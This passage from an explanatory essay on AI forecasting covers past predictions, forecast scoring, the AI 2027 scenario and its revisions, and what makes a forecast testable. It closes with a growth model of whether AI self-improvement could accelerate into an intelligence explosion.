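| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, although some contain very few people. AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more about it, or they may have chosen the field because they already expected it soon, and the table doesn't show which.

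Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed resembled the whole set, and inferred that current predictions probably had the same flaws. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this does not follow. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. If AI has not arrived by the end of 2010, three of the 10-year predictions, two of the 20-year predictions and one of the 30-year predictions have failed. Shorter predictions are overrepresented among the failures because fewer of the longer ones have reached their predicted dates. If the failures nevertheless resemble the whole set, people's predictions must have changed over time.

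AI Impacts also removed duplicates and predictions that were not about general AI, which left 65 predictions. Among people who said when AI would become more likely than not, the median year was 2037. For predictions made from 2000 onwards, the median was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers.

People who publicly volunteer a date for advanced AI tend to choose one roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey. All six public predictions from before 1980 had AI arriving in less than 30 years, but when the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers in the early 1970s, their median answer was 50 years. Michie's survey offered no options between 20 and 50 years, so the median is rough, but it still suggests that the famous early failures came from a few unusually optimistic people.

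### Kurzweil and Vinge

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made detailed predictions for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions and judged 127 (86%) entirely or essentially correct.

Outside assessors rated the predictions less favorably. *Assessing Kurzweil* describes how Armstrong divided the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and nine volunteers marked them. They judged about as many right as wrong, which Armstrong considered pretty good for predictions made ten years ahead. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), 34 volunteers marked 105 statements and found more than half strongly wrong. The 2019 result suggests that the predictions had more ways to go wrong over another decade.

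Part of the gap between Kurzweil's grades for his predictions and the volunteers' grades comes from the wording. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggests that if a prediction is unclear, readers may grade a claim Kurzweil never meant, which will usually be false. If it is vague, readers can call it true or false depending on how friendly they are to him. Some predictions were clear, though. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer, but they were still typing most of it. The volunteers graded whether each prediction was true in its target year, so they counted a prediction that came true a few years late as wrong.

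Vinge predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, and nothing has yet contradicted him. It did not arrive before 2005, though few people had expected it to, and it could still arrive by the end of 2030. Vinge attached no probability to the range, so if 2030 passed without superhuman intelligence, we could not say how wrong he was.

### Scoring a forecast

A Brier score measures how far off a probability forecast was. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

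A forecasting tournament in 2022 provides an example. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts in their subjects and others "superforecasters", who have excellent records on questions about world events. One question concerned when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts had given it 8.6%. Their scores are

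- superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955
- experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Both scores are very bad, but one question is weak evidence of forecasting skill. Suppose each group gave the same probability on ten similar questions as it did on this one, and one of the ten events happened. Their average scores would be 0.096 and 0.090, almost a tie. If only one event in fifty happened, the superforecasters would score better.

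The tournament had three more questions about AI tests, and AI again did much better than expected. Across all four, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. One underestimate of language models could explain all four mistakes, so they are not independent. But the participants weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and it cost $7.50.

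On the 38 questions with known answers, which covered weapons and climate technology as well as AI, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, neither experts nor superforecasters beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue".

### Too low and too high since 2025

Most forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after the tournament. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

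| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
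| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

Todd's forecasts on the first two rows were higher than most people's, so typical forecasters missed by even more. The most striking miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to need about thirty years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems chosen in 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them that its AI had found. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted this. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, had called Schmidt's forecast "pure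 fantasy".

Todd, who gave it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, offers two explanations for his errors. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how test scores grow. If a score doubles at regular intervals, it takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a tiny early gain can be a sign of a large one later.

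Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a similar error within weeks. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. On January 14, 2026, the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks. Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be no higher than about 40 hours.

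In February METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. This was below the 24 hours Cotra had forecast, but with ten months left in the year she concluded that her forecast was much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. The 12-hour estimate is uncertain (the range is 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had only 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

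In August Cotra checked ten other predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had given five easier tasks about an 80% chance each of being done by the end of the year, and five harder ones about 20%. AI had already played a Pokémon game about as well as a ten-year-old and solved the hardest problem of that year's Mathematical Olympiad, but it had not organised a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% sooner than she had predicted. The tally supports this less clearly. Two or three of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones were done, with more than four months left. Her probabilities implied about four and one by the end of the year, so they may turn out to be accurate.

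Forecasts of very fast progress have also been wrong. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reviewed a fast scenario he had taken seriously, in which AI would have a time horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat faster than the historical trend but well short of the fast scenario. Six months later, Opus 4.6 exceeded eight hours on METR's central estimate.

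*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that its measurable predictions for 2025 were coming true at about 65% of the forecast pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. In a separate survey for 2025, forecasters were about right on AI's test scores but underestimated its revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Todd's "almost everyone" therefore fits 2026 better than 2025.

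The boldest public predictions have usually been too early. An anonymous website, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), counts four misses among five settled forecasts:

- The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
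- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to write 90% of code in 2025.

The website picks "the loudest" predictions, so its tally is weak evidence about ordinary forecasters. Amodei's forecast was too early but partly right, since by May 2026 AI was writing over 80% of the approved code at his own company. Both results can be true because panels of forecasters give cautious medians, while newspapers quote the people with the most dramatic dates.

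### What AI researchers expect

Few of these forecasts concern an intelligence explosion. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers to judge an argument for one: once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. About 29% of respondents thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about even odds, and half thought it unlikely.

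In a more recent study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about their views and the reasons for them. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of such automation, though they disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies.

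These numbers do not measure what the field as a whole believes. The interviewers invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found some through papers on self-improvement and others through earlier participants, so people who already took the idea seriously were more likely to be included.

The definition of an intelligence explosion also matters. Field and colleagues told participants that it meant AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth", until the process no longer needed people. AI's time horizon has grown roughly exponentially for years, at a fairly steady pace and with people in charge. A researcher could therefore accept the growth part of the definition without expecting progress to speed up.

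Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In the 2016 survey, the typical researcher expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. When researchers were asked about automating every occupation, the typical answer was 122 years, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Researchers also gave later dates when asked for the probability by a given year than when asked for the year at a given probability.

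In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked some of the 352 researchers' nearer-term predictions from the same survey and found them remarkably accurate. For example, the researchers had expected that AI would probably be writing high-school history essays by then. The article's writer would be in awe of them "if not for the second survey", which followed in 2022.

### From test scores to an unprecedented event

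Someone who predicts AI test scores well may still be a poor guide to an intelligence explosion. Armstrong and Sotala drew on research showing that experts do well on tasks that repeat and give quick feedback, and badly on unique tasks without feedback. Forecasters of test scores learn within months whether they were right, but nobody has ever had feedback on a forecast of an intelligence explosion.

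A forecaster can also get test scores right just by extending the trend, one of the simple rules that individuals in the 2022 tournament failed to beat. But an intelligence explosion would break the trend. Todd's early forecasts went wrong when progress changed speed. Von Foerster's formula, by contrast, was accurate for decades but failed once the feedback loop had weakened.

The tournament provides a direct but limited test of whether short-term forecasting skill carries over to long-term questions. The most accurate participants did not share a view of the long-term risks to humanity, although they might be expected to if their skill carried over. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about those risks were all close to zero. The same question applies to AI systems that make forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that these systems now match or beat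 the best people on ordinary questions, and that researchers still need to find out how this skill declines on less ordinary ones.

Forecasters can also be wrong about one level of claim and right about the next. Most underestimated how well AI would do at mathematics but correctly expected that GDP and employment would not yet change much, so it would be a mistake to make every AI forecast earlier by the amount that the mathematics forecasts missed. But people who repeatedly underestimated AI test scores have good reason to raise their next score forecast. The tournament's organisers will partly test forecasters' views on larger questions in 2030, when they check whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

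## What must a forecast say before it can be tested?

Nobody can score a prediction without knowing what its author meant. A company that says "AI will soon improve itself" may be making a forecast, announcing a goal, or describing what its software already does.

### Six kinds of statement

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, and sort predictions into four types:

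- Timelines and outcomes give a date for a milestone, such as a machine passing the Turing test by 2000.
- Scenarios state what will follow if some condition holds, for example that human-level AI will cause mass unemployment if it is cheap to run and easy to copy.
- Plans state that a method will work if someone tries it, such as building AI by scanning a human brain and simulating the scan.
- Issues and metastatements are claims about the field as a whole, including claims that AI is impossible.

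This list leaves out goals because someone stating a goal says only what they want, without claiming, as a planner does, that a method would work. It also leaves out descriptions of the present, which are not predictions, and extrapolation, which is a way of making predictions rather than a type of prediction. Readers of news reports can mistake all three for forecasts. The table lists stories and conditional predictions separately because "scenario" has also come to mean a detailed story about the future.

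| Kind of statement | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the present | AI agents at OpenAI work 3.1 days for every day of human work. | Usage records with a different total |
| Extrapolation | If the current trend holds, AI will make programmers 20 times faster by May 2028. | A break in the trend |
| Forecast | There is a 6% chance of "powerful AI" by early 2027. | The event happening, though one surprise is weak evidence |
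| Conditional prediction | If AI can do all of scientists' intellectual work, technology will advance by centuries within a few years. | AI doing this work without such an advance |
| Scenario | *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story | Events taking a different course, not just a different date |
| Goal | OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. | Nothing, because people can miss a goal but a goal cannot be false |

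Conditional predictions are easy to confuse with forecasts of a date. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, imagines that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries and robotics, and compares three views of what follows. On the "fast takeoff" view, AI soon becomes capable enough to produce centuries' worth of new technology within months or even days. On the "slow takeoff" view, the change takes years because AI must first automate factories and chip production. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, perhaps because automation only keeps research going at its old pace.

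Holders of each of the three views can agree that AI will reach the milestone in 2028. If it did, they would all have the date right, but nobody would yet know which view of the aftermath was correct.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's best-known dates for automating AI research began as goals. In October 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported that the company was "aiming" to build an AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The technology news site The Information described the same dates as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Harvey (2025) wrote in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that the company was "tracking toward" them, which sounds like a progress report.

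Whether a company's statement is read as a goal or a forecast matters when the date arrives. A company can miss a goal because it changed its priorities, even if it judged the technology correctly. Goals also come without probabilities, and some managers set targets they expect to miss half the time.

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that "according to our measurements" the company had reached the first goal. The same post defined a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged the result itself.

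The definition allows for a lot of human help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 days of agent work per day of human work measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

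A comparison with real interns would be more informative. When The Information asked Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, about progress towards the goal, he said he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks. That is one employee's opinion, but outsiders could test it by giving interns and the model the same tasks and having researchers grade the results without knowing which results came from the model.

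OpenAI still has time to publish such a test for its 2028 goal. It says the planned researcher will work "under human supervision", so reaching the goal would not by itself show full automation. The company also says it may slow or stop development if it cannot make its systems safe enough. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026.

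### Making a vague claim testable

The claim "AI will soon improve itself" needs six more details before it can be tested. The values in this table are only examples.

| Missing part | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | How fast the leading AI company's models improve on an agreed set of tests |
| Threshold | This pace would fall by less than 25% if all the technical staff left |
| Date | By December 31, 2028 |
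| Probability | 40% |
| Conditions | No government or company pauses the training of leading models for more than three months |
| Judge | Three outside evaluators with access to the company's records |

No company will dismiss its researchers to settle a forecast, but the judges could ask one to assign 40 projects at random, half to AI alone and half to the usual teams of people and AI. If the teams finished all 20 of their projects and AI alone finished 16 of similar quality, removing people would have reduced output by 20%. The experiment would still miss some of what people do, such as deciding which projects to start.

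Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* applied similar steps to a real claim. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027 that would at least match Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines. Redwood interpreted this to mean AI that could do virtually all AI research, as well as most other research and office work that people can do remotely. It proposed counting the prediction as false if AI clearly could do none of this by the start of July 2027.

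Anthropic's wording also didn't specify a probability. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, whereas "could", which the company used elsewhere, might mean 25%. Redwood assumed about 50% and gave its own estimate of 6%.

The article then worked backwards to estimate what would have to happen first for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027. AI would need to make Anthropic's research engineers 1.8 times faster by March 2026 and about five times faster by September, and to take over research engineering entirely by December. People can use such milestones to revise their plans before the deadline. But these were Redwood's guesses about what Anthropic should expect, so Anthropic could miss one and reply that it had never predicted it. Forecasters avoid this dispute by publishing their own intermediate predictions.

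### How a definition can triple a date

The 25% threshold comes from Cotra's definition of the full automation of AI research. In Cotra (2026), *Six milestones for AI automation*, she calls the number "pretty arbitrary" and describes three milestones based on what would happen if people stopped working in a sector:

- Adequacy is the first point at which machines can make any progress at all without people. Farming has not reached it, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle.
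- Parity is the first point at which removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people.
- Supremacy is the first point at which progress would speed up if the people left. Chess has reached it, since a human partner now only adds to a chess computer's costs.

People may still matter a great deal at parity. For example, a company that would lose 60% of its progress without people and 70% without AI has passed parity but still badly needs both. Cotra's 25% threshold is somewhat beyond parity. She applies the three milestones to both AI research and AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants, for a total of six milestones.

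In April 2026 Cotra thought AI research had probably not reached adequacy. She expected that agents working alone would get stuck and that progress would stop within weeks. She was not certain, and pointed out that adequacy will be hard to notice because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it.

Cotra writes that changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. Suppose that for the next year, removing people would stop all progress, and that the loss then falls steadily to 25% over the following two years. A forecaster who means adequacy will say "one year" and one who uses the 25% threshold will say "three years", although they expect the same events. If the milestones were about fifty years away, the same two-year gap would change the forecast by only 4%.

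The definition of AGI also affects forecasts of the step from AGI to superintelligence. Cotra notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a milder kind of AI, which makes that step look longer than it would under a stricter definition.

### What *AI 2027* predicted

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. In this scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. In early 2026 OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. In March 2027 it develops a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, yet its algorithms improve only four times faster because other steps hold up the research.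 During 2027 AI surpasses people at every task. The story has two endings, one in which the developers slow down and one in which they continue at full speed.

The five writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for all this to happen, but considered it plausible that AI's progress during that year would be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030.

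The most likely year and the median can differ widely. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%. The forecaster sees a 75% chance that the milestone will not arrive by the end of 2027.

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that *The Guardian* and others had compared the old most likely year with new medians. This made the delay look larger than it was, though the medians had also moved several years later. The single year in the title *AI 2027* probably added to the confusion.

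Readers can still check a scenario against events, as its writers did when they estimated that AI was progressing at about 75% of the story's pace. The story also has China merging its AI research under state control from mid-2026, but in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found no sign of this. Measuring pace this way assumes that events are following the story's path at a different speed. Even if AI progressed at 10% of the predicted pace, someone could call the scenario late rather than wrong, so its writers would need to state the pace below which they would count it as wrong.

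### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has kept revising its forecasts. It uses three milestones besides the superhuman coder:

- Automated Coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
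- Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project also calls this AGI.

The first two resemble Cotra's parity because they compare the effect of losing the people with the effect of losing the AI. A company could pass either while people still contributed a lot. The table shows the medians of the two main forecasters.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
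|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

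Both had earlier given much later dates. In 2018, Kokotajlo's forecasts implied a median of roughly 2070, but by the end of 2022 he had moved to 2027. Lifland moved from 2060 to 2050 in 2022, after badly underestimating AI's progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

In 2025 both moved their forecasts later. Lifland cited corrections to the group's forecasting model, and Kokotajlo wrote in November that events were running somewhat slower than in the scenario. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group's next model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

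In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* and reported that AI's time horizon was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo now put the doubling time at 4 months instead of 5.5. He also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. He based this on his impression of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, rather than on a measured trend. At a constant doubling time of four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

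*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on programmers' uplift from AI. In its simplest form, the uplift method extrapolates from three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. If uplift had been only 1.2 in August, the date would be May 2029.

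Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing such trends by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still hold. Moore's law passes fairly well, since it survived several changes of technology. The uplift trend is more fragile, because a different release date for one model would have changed it considerably. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But the later survey covered an unusually strong model, and correcting for this raises the doubling time to about 3.5 months.

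Kokotajlo got similar dates from the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods, which he found striking. But he chose the main inputs to all three himself, and the group acknowledged that its existing views might have unconsciously influenced such choices. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the three forecasts were independent.

The November revision followed METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. Their 2025 model had moved the dates later partly because it assumed little speedup at this stage, which the new estimate contradicted. All the writers now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher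 in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much, and put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

### Updating a forecast or saving a belief

A changed date can be a sign of honesty or of evasion. If someone predicts full automation by 2027 and it does not happen, they might explain what they misjudged and give a new probability, or they might say that "full automation" only ever meant AI that writes most of the code.

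One test of forecasters is whether their past revisions went in a predictable direction. Forecasters who expect to move their date later next year should move it now, so nobody should be able to predict which way their next revision will go. Someone who has added a year every year for a decade fails this test. Kokotajlo passes, because he moved his AGI date earlier until 2022 and later during 2025, then moved his dates earlier again in 2026. His current forecast could still be inaccurate, because a person can react honestly to every new result and still overreact.

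The group also publishes its old forecasts, gives reasons for changing them and grades its scenario. In November it admitted that events had differed from its model's predictions, and examined what might be wrong with the model.

Other changes make the record harder to score. The headline milestone shifted from the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder and then to the Superhuman AI Researcher, so readers cannot directly compare the dates in successive headlines. In August the group also stated explicitly that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically possible. It had been unclear about this before, and only some members had made that assumption. The condition is reasonable, but it could excuse a missed forecast unless the forecasters say how large a slowdown would count. OpenAI's two-week pause, for example, might or might not be large enough.

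The November forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate. If METR finds that the speedup was much smaller, the group should move its dates later again, which would show that it updates in both directions.

### Can predictions of a singularity fail?

A forecast of a singularity can fail if it gives a date, though a single failure rarely settles whether a singularity will ever come. Critics say that predictions of a singularity cannot fail because believers can always postpone it, but this is true only of the claim that it will come "eventually", which no observation by any date would contradict.

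Suppose a believer gives full automation by the end of 2028 a 60% chance and a doubter gives it 10%. If a reader starts out trusting them equally, the believer's share of that trust should rise from 50% to 86% if it happens and fall only to 31% if it doesn't. Several such forecasts would quickly shift the reader's trust toward one of them. If the believer gave the same probabilities as the doubter to everything observable, no outcome could change how much the reader trusts each of them, so the belief could not fail a test.

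The table lists suggested observations that would count for and against each level of claim, once the claim has a date. The exact thresholds are debatable, but forecasters should choose them before the results come in.

| Level of claim | Evidence against it | Evidence against denying it |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps researchers | In a randomised trial, teams with AI achieve no more than teams without it. | The teams with AI achieve clearly more. |
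| AI leads most research work | People have to plan or rescue most of a random sample of projects. | AI plans and completes most of them, and people only supervise. |
| Full automation | Progress falls by half when AI works without people. | Progress does not fall at all. |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | With staff and computing power held constant, each year's progress is smaller than the last. | With both held constant, each year's progress is larger than the last. |
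| Intelligence explosion | Two years after full automation, AI has advanced by about two years at the old pace. | AI has advanced by ten years at the old pace. |
| Singularity | Ordinary forecasts of population and the economy remain as accurate as before. | Such forecasts become no better than guesses, even a few months ahead. |

Sceptical forecasts must also be specific enough to test. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) gives both a date and a probability, which many sceptical claims lack. It also warns that proving a technology will not happen is harder than it seems, citing experts who dismissed flight and spaceflight. Optimists have been wrong too, as when they predicted self-driving cars in 1958 and again in 2016.

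A forecaster who gives an event less than a 1% chance loses a lot of credibility if it happens but gains little if it doesn't. If one forecaster gives transformative AGI by 2043 less than a 1% chance and another gives it 20%, and 2043 passes without it, a reader who trusted both equally should raise the sceptic's share of that trust only from 50% to about 55%. Sceptics who want to be proved right sooner also need to make intermediate predictions, such as naming a task that AI will still be unable to do in 2028.

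Some sceptical arguments contain no prediction, so someone has to derive one before they can be tested. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that machines cannot match human minds, because any consistent formal system contains a true statement that it cannot prove but that people can recognise as true. His argument puts no limit on what a machine might achieve in practice, but Armstrong and colleagues derive from it the weaker, testable claim that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. They warn against making an argument stronger or weaker than its author intended in the process.

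They also examine the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider who criticised AI research in 1965. Dreyfus correctly foresaw that the optimism of the time would fade and that computers would struggle with ambiguous language. But he also suggested that computers might be near the limit of their abilities. They later beat every human at chess, so evidence that a problem is harder than expected doesn't show that nobody will solve it.

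Someone who expects no takeoff can be equally specific. Using Cotra's measure, they might give a 90% chance that, in the two years after AI can do all the intellectual work in battery research, batteries will improve at most twice as fast as they did over the previous twenty years.

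## Under what conditions would self-improvement speed itself up?

Suppose AI took over all the research at a leading AI company. Each improvement would give the company more AI researchers or better ones, but the next improvement would also be harder to find. Progress would speed up only if research labour grew fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. Forecasters have compared these two effects using an equation that economists use to explain how research raises productivity across a whole economy.

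### The growth model

Chan and colleagues, who want governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion, give the equation in a supplement to their September 2026 article:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software. If new software does the same work with half the computing power, A has doubled.
- t is time, so dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is the amount of research labour.
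- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they add less than that because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. At β = 0, a fixed team improves the software by the same percentage every year. At β = 1, it adds only the same amount every year, so the percentage shrinks.

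Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the equation and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

(dA/dt) / A = c × A^(λ−β)

Here c is another constant, equal to k^λ. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. If r is greater than 1, meaning λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises whenever A rises, so progress speeds up. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and if r is less than 1, it slows down. One can also read r as the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once.

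Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI research, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, which is how long better software has recently taken to double training efficiency. The table compares their case with two others that have the same β and first doubling time.

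| | λ = 1.40 (r = 1.39) | λ = 1.01 (r = 1) | λ = 0.81 (r = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.2 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 5.9 months |
| Sixth doubling | 1.2 months | 4.5 months | 9.0 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 13.6 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 41 months | 75 months |
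| Growth rate afterwards | 11 times faster | Unchanged | 71% slower |
| Reaches infinity | At 19 months | Never | Never |

In the first case, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at the old pace takes about five weeks. But this growth is hyperbolic, and its doubling times add up to only 4.5 / (1 − 0.763), or about 19 months, so the equation must fail before then. Anyone who forecasts a tenfold speedup at month 17 has to explain why the equation would still hold about two months before that limit.

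The value λ = 0.81 is only an illustration, but it gives an r of 0.80, close to a published estimate of 0.83 for chess software cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). With λ = 0.81, the same nine doublings take more than six years, so a modest change in one uncertain number changes the result from an explosion to a slowdown.

The speed of an explosion depends on more than r. If λ and β were both half as large as Chan and colleagues assume, r would still be 1.39, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last, and the tenfold speedup would take 32 months instead of 17. Their λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. The 17-month estimate may therefore be too short even if r is right.

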